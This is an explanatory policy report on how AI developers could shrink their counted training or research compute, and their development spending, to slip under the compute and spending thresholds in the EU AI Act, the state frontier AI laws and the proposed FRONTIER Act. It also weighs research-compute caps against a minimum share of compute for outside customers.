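# How AI developers could get around limits on research compute, and the case for reserving a minimum share for outside customers

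## What AI developers use compute for, and three ways to limit it

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, while accountants measure it in money. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need compute both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. That was roughly 17 times its capacity two years earlier.

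Compute is easier to count than ideas or talent, and several laws and proposals regulate developers by how much compute or money they put into training and research. Somebody has to decide which workloads count under these rules, and the developer, which knows its own workloads best, makes many of those decisions. A developer can try to avoid a limit through reclassification, which means recording a workload or cost under a heading that the rule does not restrict.

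### What the chips do

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, chips run text through the model, compare each prediction with what came next, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running text through the model (the forward pass) takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and tracing the error back through it (the backward pass) takes about four more. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass.

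Developers experiment for a long time before the final training run, which produces the model they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what else they spend compute on: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that are trained but never released. In a typical experiment, a team trains a small model with a new mix of data or a new design. If it does better than a model trained the old way, the team tests the change on a larger model.

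Reinforcement learning usually follows the text-predicting phase of training. The model attempts a task many times, such as a programming problem with tests that the answer must pass. Developers call each attempt a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the chips then adjust the parameters to make whatever scored well more likely. Producing a rollout is inference, the same operation that answers a customer's question, so inference makes up a good part of what a developer counts as training. Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model.

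Developers also use their own models internally. An employee may ask a model to summarise a contract or find a bug that is delaying a training run. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, may design experiments and launch them overnight. Some of this internal use is clearly research and some is office work, but much of it falls between the two. For example, the same coding assistant may tidy up the billing system and speed up the training code. External inference is inference for customers outside the developer and its affiliates, whether they pay or use a free version.

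All these jobs consist essentially of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same AI chips can do any of them, though not with equal efficiency. Denain and Wu assume that inference-heavy work keeps a smaller fraction of a chip's arithmetic units busy than ordinary training does. Developers do move chips between jobs. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has also written its own software layer to distribute work across four makes of chip. In March 2025, when AI-generated pictures brought a flood of new users, OpenAI hurriedly borrowed compute from its research division to serve them, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the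 investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre could therefore learn how much work they were able to do, but not what kind of work they were doing.

### How the spending divides

Research compute here means all the compute a developer uses to make better models, including final training runs. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

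The OpenAI figure comes from press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which makes the research item $2 billion. It added this to the training item, for a total of $5 billion, because OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes training from research. Estimating the cost of the final runs took more guesswork. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model of the period, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which works out to between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for all final runs that year, including those for other models, was roughly $500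 million.

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026: $141 million and $216 million, each over a twelve-month period. For most of their final runs, Denain and Wu started from an estimate of the FLOP involved and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

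Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Since neither utilisation nor price is public, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They also matched each spending period to models that came out about a quarter later, because a company pays for a model months before releasing it.

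The exact percentages are unreliable. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, but it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. Z.ai's total includes compute bought from other firms but excludes its own hardware. The broad finding is more reliable. Even if GPT-4.5 had cost the full $1.2 billion, that run would have made up less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute.

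These figures are also shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different. Experiments lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so final runs probably take a larger share of FLOP than of spending. A company's measured split between experiments and final training would depend on whether a rule counted FLOP or dollars.

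The split of compute between research and customers changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after research took the larger share the year before. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts the share of OpenAI's compute going to inference at 40%, so Epoch AI's own estimates differ. Epoch AI has also compiled dollar figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai from press reports and stock-exchange documents.

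The newest numbers come from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, filed publicly on October 26, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold.

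| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use | at most $3.02 billion, including free access | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
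| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

Anthropic kept about two thirds of its compute for research and internal use. It wrote in the prospectus that demand had consistently exceeded the compute it had available, so a shortage of buyers does not explain the low share for customers. The company did not disclose how it decides the split.

Developers also differ in which compute they count as their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Until 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Identical customer requests could therefore count as external inference for one developer and be left out of another's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026),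 the choice of method may change a developer's estimated total by 10% to 25%.

An invented developer makes the rules easier to compare. It has 100 units of compute and uses them as follows:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| External inference | 40 |
| Research: final training runs | 6 |
| Research: experiments, including synthetic data and unreleased models | 44 |
| Research: internal use that is hard to classify | 10 |

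The 60 to 40 split matches Anthropic's in 2025, and 6 units out of 60, or 10%, is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. The 10 units of internal use are a guess. Anthropic includes internal use under research and development in its accounts and doesn't list it separately.

### Why some people want to limit research compute

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

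Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reprinted an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

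It names no mechanism and does not contain the word "compute". thezvi thinks this vagueness helped to gather signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. The vagueness also leaves open which mechanism to use. Limiting compute is an obvious candidate because, once AI agents do the work of researchers, a company can add researchers by giving the agents more chips.

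The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, goes further and proposes that analysts first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed a threshold, government would encourage it to shift compute and staff towards serving customers and building applications, or towards safety research. IFP acknowledges that slowing down could delay benefits that more capable AI might bring, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, but argues that the redirected compute would still be useful.

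### Thresholds, caps and minimums

A coverage threshold determines which developers or models fall under a law. The EU and some US states set theirs in training FLOP, while a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use development spending. Suppose a law applies to any developer with more than 20 units of training compute. If only final training runs count, the hypothetical developer has 6 units and the law does not apply to it. If experiments count too, it has 50 and must comply, perhaps by publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents. Either way, it can keep using all 60 of its research units, because the threshold does not limit compute use.

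A cap sets the maximum amount of compute a developer may use for a restricted purpose. With a cap of 50 units on research compute, the developer in the example would have to cut 10 units of research or persuade the regulator that its 10 units of internal use are not research.

A minimum allocation requires a developer to devote at least a given share of its compute to a named purpose. If the minimum for external inference is 50%, the hypothetical developer has to raise its external inference compute from 40 units to 50. One proposal would set the share at 70%. No government has yet imposed such a minimum on AI developers.

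A cap of 50 units on research compute stays at 50 however many chips the developer buys, whereas a 50% minimum for customers lets research grow with the developer's total compute. Under that minimum, a developer with 200 units could use up to 100 for research if it found customers for the other 100. A cap can also be a percentage, and "at most 50% for research" would be the same rule as "at least 50% for customers" if every unit of compute were clearly either research or external inference.

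The cap and the minimum differ in how they treat the 10 units of unclear internal use. If the developer persuades the regulator that these units are ordinary office work, its research compute falls to 50 units on paper, and it meets the cap without changing how it uses its chips. The same argument does not help it meet the minimum, because office work is not service to an outside customer, so external inference stays at 40 units.

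## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and US states: what can be left out of the count

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP. A developer that trains a model above the threshold takes on duties such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting accidents. But the developer counts its own compute, and if it can leave enough out, it avoids these duties without changing the model.

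### The four laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, track serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate models itself. These extra duties took effect on August 2, 2025, shortly after the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

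California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

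The revenue test lets a well-funded laboratory with few customers avoid the heavier duties, however much compute it uses. Moving training into a subsidiary doesn't exempt a company with high revenue, because the test also counts affiliates' revenue.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, but replaced that definition with California's in an amendment signed on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10²⁶ threshold, list of work to count and $500 million test as California's law.

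Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions match California's, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, for large frontier developers only. A company that calculates its biggest model's training compute as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to let an auditor check that number.

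Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models so far exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A federal executive order on frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

### What the Commission counts

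In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute for every parameter update and for generating synthetic data that the provider keeps private, even the data it discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the provider has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

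Providers need not count compute used for tests that only measure a model, or for experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something. They may also leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning, or a parent model, whose outputs are used to train another model. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data is also exempt, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

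A developer could exploit this last exemption by using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data, publishing the data and subtracting that compute from its total. Its competitors would get the data too, but the developer might accept that if the subtraction took the model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Estimates may also be off by 30% if they reflect the provider's best judgement. A reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be acceptable even if the true number were 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

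The state laws are much less detailed. They list work that the count "shall include", but have no rule on synthetic data, parent models or failed experiments. A regulator could argue that the list is incomplete. The developer could answer that the threshold covers only compute used to train the model, and that an abandoned experiment did not train it. California, at least, must revisit its definitions regularly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify them.

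### Fine-tuning, model expansion and distillation

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes techniques that make a model more capable while adding little to its counted training compute. It covers the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Newer rules have closed some of the gaps it describes.

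Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but if fine-tuning is counted separately, both runs stay below the 10²⁶ threshold. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it only when it totals more than 15%.

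Pistillo and Villalobos took the 15% from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. In their version, cutting the error by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4% more. They chose 2% because the error varies randomly by about 1%, so a smaller improvement could be luck. But the formula describes ordinary training on general text, and fine-tuning can improve a model more with less compute. They themselves cite a case in which 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks.

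The EU and the three states now count all the compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own models. In the EU, a gap remains where one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. So a company that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to another company's model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not become a provider, even though the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

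There is a case for tolerating this. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, objected that adding the two amounts together could give a small firm all the duties of a systemic-risk provider for slightly changing a model just under the threshold.

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a small trained model. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. In one experiment, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute, and training the small model took 1% of the total. Across several studies, Pistillo and Villalobos found compute savings of 20% to 76%.

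The Commission's guidance requires providers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build into a new model, so a developer can't count only the second stage and ignore the small model. The state laws probably have the same effect, since expanding a model looks like a "material modification". Even a full count will be lower than for an ordinary model of the same ability, because the developer has used fewer FLOP.

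Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the US and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or even to 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴. The lowest figures assume a 76% saving in compute, which comes from a small image model. The other savings come mostly from language models that are tiny by current standards, so nobody can say with much confidence how far to lower the threshold for a frontier model.

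Distillation leaves the largest gap. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Two related methods from reinforcement learning also reuse old models. In kickstarting, a new agent learns a task partly from trained agents, and in one experiment it needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation, which uses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one, cut the compute needed to match the old agent by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to beat it by a factor of 2 to 5.

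If only the student model's training counts, the compute used to train its teacher is left out. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a student should fall under the law whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. Alternatively, regulators could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. A factor of ten is at the high end of what their evidence supports. In the direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a factor of 2.5.

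New York nearly adopted the first remedy. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the 2026 amendment removed that clause. The European Commission exempted the parent model's training from the start, although it counts the compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the distilled model. Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets them as including the parent's training compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model. For the systemic-risk threshold, however, the annex explicitly excludes that compute.

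One could defend the exemption by arguing that the developer of a teacher model above the threshold already has duties because of that model. The state laws partly support this defence, because they apply to anyone who has *trained* a frontier model. A company with an unreleased teacher of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer, and if it is large, its safety framework must cover internal use. But it would still not have to publish a transparency report when it released a student of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The defence fails completely if the teacher is also below the threshold.

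### How much of a project to count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count all the compute they spend on a project. This includes compute for work that contributed only indirectly, such as preparing data or training a teacher model, and for versions of the model that they tried and dropped. Otherwise, developers have a reason to shift as much of the project as possible into exempt work.

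One example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved the model by distilling from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. This was not evasion, because no legal threshold was at stake, but it shows that a developer can make a model look smaller by leaving out earlier training that the model relied on.

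The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in May 2024 that favour a narrower count. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and let the calculation vary with context. It would leave out recomputation and discarded branches, which are model versions that a developer trains and then abandons. Recomputation means deleting intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight, so leaving out recomputation can reduce the count by a quarter.

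In this invented example, the choice of what to count decides whether the state laws apply. A developer trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates 7.5 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at two FLOP per parameter for each token. The developer keeps the data private and uses the best fifth of it. Training the model it intends to release takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During development, it also abandons two other versions, which used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and from which the researchers learned what to avoid.

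| Work, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | End-to-end training only | Commission's method | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples | not counted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher's training | not counted | not counted | 5 |
| Abandoned versions | not counted | not counted | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

Only the whole-project count exceeds the states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If this is the developer's biggest project and the states accept the narrow count, then without lying about anything, the developer legally has never trained a frontier model and has no obligations under their rules. In the EU, the final run alone is six times the limit, so the project exceeds it under all three methods. The Commission's exemptions would matter for a project about a tenth of this size.

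Companies have practical reasons for wanting to count less. The industry submission on the EU guidelines argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in a final run, and that they can't isolate the compute behind the portions they do use. The Commission's method largely avoids this difficulty because it also counts the compute spent on discarded samples, so nobody has to trace which samples were used. Developers still have to log the compute when they generate the data, and know which model the data is for.

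The submission also warned that developers might skip small safety improvements if the extra training could push a model over the threshold. Casper and colleagues share this concern and would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. But the exemption would give developers another way to reclassify compute, because much safety work also makes a model more useful. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

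Their rule for free public resources is stricter than the Commission's. Developers could leave out the compute behind other people's open models and data, but regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. This would stop a developer from lowering its total by publishing its own synthetic data first. They also recommend a separate spending threshold, since paying people to write data is expensive but uses no AI compute.

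The hardest problem for a broad count is deciding where a project ends. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and many experiments help several later models. If an experiment improves five models, a regulator could count all its compute toward each of them, split it equally among them, or count it only toward the first. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain. A narrow count gives auditors a clearer boundary but leaves out most of the compute.

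### When a model thinks for longer

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss what happens after training. A developer can improve a model's answers by using more inference compute on each request. A reasoning model, for example, writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. A developer can also have a model generate many answers and then pick the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments that measured the trade-off between training and inference compute. On a set of maths problems, generating ten times as many answers helped as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. They estimate that for most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 100 times the training compute before the gains level off, though the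 gains continue for longer in maths and coding.

A developer could exploit this by deliberately training a smaller model and making up the difference with inference. But the threshold becomes less informative even if no developer intends to exploit it. Suppose a developer honestly counts 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a whole project and releases the model. A year later, it lets the model run 100 times as long on hard problems. The model may now do things that would once have required training above 10²⁶ FLOP, yet its parameters and its compute count are unchanged. Customers can often choose how long a model runs, so the same model can have quite different abilities for different customers.

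Legislators chose training compute because it used to predict fairly well what a model could do. That prediction becomes less accurate as a model's ability depends more on inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. They put normal inference for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If the model used 10¹⁴ instead, they would treat it as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. However, the conversion rate differs from task to task, and regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models that could cross the threshold in this way.

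They also point out that heavy inference is expensive, which may limit its use. A company could hardly afford a thousandfold increase in inference for every message to a popular chatbot. Cost offers less protection against the disasters the state laws are meant to prevent, such as a major cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, because a few very expensive requests might be enough to cause one.

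## The FRONTIER Act's threshold for development spending

The FLOP thresholds in Europe and US states depend on how a developer counts the compute behind each model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also use a FLOP threshold to determine which developers it covers, but its heavier duties would apply only to those that earn and spend a lot of money. Spending is measured across all of a company's AI development, so nobody has to assign each experiment to a model. The company still has to decide which costs count as development, and if the same chips also serve customers, that decision can change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

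### The case for regulating companies

The idea goes back at least to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it, whatever the size of any particular model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

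They thought that training compute was becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at maths and coding. A California bill vetoed by the governor that month would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, because its threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting a model's training compute was also getting harder. If a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, legislators have to decide whether the old model's obligations also apply to the new one. They don't have to decide this if the law already applies to the company.

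Some dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a developer may fail to guard a secret training method, or may hire a saboteur. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US regulators supervise largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

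Spending is also a practical measure. Legislators with no technical training can understand it, and the list of top spenders changes more slowly than the list of best models. A high threshold exempts start-ups and saves time for regulators, who have few AI experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a threshold could miss dangerous models from smaller companies if the most worrying abilities became cheap to develop.

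The venture capital firm a16z wanted a revenue threshold. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that training costs are hard to assign when several companies contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million to train, a regulator could put the cost at $10 million or $50 million. They estimated that the final training run for one DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the model, by both companies, cost closer to $1 billion.

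They also estimated that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, which roughly matches OpenAI's spending in 2024. A $100 million threshold that included this earlier research could therefore apply to a start-up. But a company with high revenue has customers and can afford lawyers and auditors.

This argument is good on who can bear the cost of compliance but weaker on danger, since a laboratory can build a very capable model before it has many customers. Costs are also easier to assign when a law is based on a company's total spending. A developer's $10 million of fine-tuning counts as $10 million, whoever paid for the original model. Few start-ups spend $1 billion on research.

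### What the bill would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It grew out of a broader draft they had released in June. Judging by the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft relied on revenue, with a minimum of $50 million for any frontier developer, and otherwise largely followed the state laws' definitions. The spending tests seem to have been added between June and July. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to large research investments would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

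To fall into any of the bill's three tiers, a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. To reach a higher tier, it must pass both a revenue test and a spending test, counting its affiliates and the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
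|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
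| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

A large developer's yearly auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. In the top tier, the licensed organisation (which the bill calls an independent verification organization) also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records and must report to the government at least every six months. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

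The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, whichever of the three tiers the developer was in. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. A developer that dropped out of the top tier could still receive such an order, but it would no longer have the outside organisation best placed to notice that one was needed.

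LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

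The revision could change how much a developer gains by moving down a tier. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties in the areas the bill covers, and its sponsors aimed this clause at laws in California, New York and Illinois. The November outline would let more protective state laws remain in force. A company that escaped a federal duty might still face a similar one under state law, such as Illinois's yearly audit.

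### Which costs count

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" that is "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This covers researchers' salaries and payments for training data as well as compute, and it isn't limited to language models. A technology company that had trained just one model above the FLOP threshold would also have to count what it spent on developing AI for cars or advertising. This makes some kinds of reclassification pointless, because moving a researcher from the chatbot team to the robotics team leaves the total unchanged.

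Under the definition, it also doesn't matter whether the company expensed or capitalised a cost. Expensing a cost means recording all of it in the current period. Capitalising it means recording an asset, such as a data centre full of chips, and spreading the cost over the asset's useful life. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips purely for training and spreads the cost evenly over five years. After six months, its accounts show only $300 million as an expense, but the full $3 billion counts under the bill.

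OpenAI spread its research compute costs over several years, so Epoch AI doubled the reported figure to estimate the actual amount for 2024. A threshold based on the yearly expense would have missed half of that amount.

But because the whole purchase counts at once, it drops out of the total after 36 months, even if the chips are still training models. A developer that rented the same chips would keep adding the rent to its total every month. On a plain reading, then, a company that owns old chips has a lower total than one that rents them, even if both do the same research.

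A developer would gain little under the FRONTIER Act by changing the date of a payment. The Act applies its test on the first day of every month to spending over the previous 36 months, so a payment counts in 36 monthly tests no matter when the company makes it. Carnegie's sample trigger instead uses calendar years, so a developer near the limit could try to push a large bill from December into January.

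Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the threshold, so a developer with $9.9 billion in qualifying expenditures could enter the top tier by spending another $100 million to protect its models from theft. An exemption like the one Casper and colleagues propose for safety work would avoid this. But if evaluation were exempt, a developer could call many of its experiments evaluations, since most experiments involve testing a model. The bill's drafters chose the rule that is harder to game, though it somewhat weakens the incentive for developers near the threshold to spend on security and evaluation.

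A developer might also try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this objection and replied that US courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The bill includes affiliates to prevent this, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is connected to it through one in certain other ways. Such definitions usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, this one might leave out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. If the parent had spent $6 billion and the laboratory $5 billion, each would then fall below the $10 billion threshold. A court might well reject that reading, and adding the words "directly or" would remove the problem.

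### Chips that serve customers and do research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply deals with a company that splits itself up. A company can also split its costs between research and serving customers, without any sham, because the bill gives no method for dividing the cost of chips that do both. Anthropic runs all its compute as a shared pool, so this division could affect most of its compute spending.

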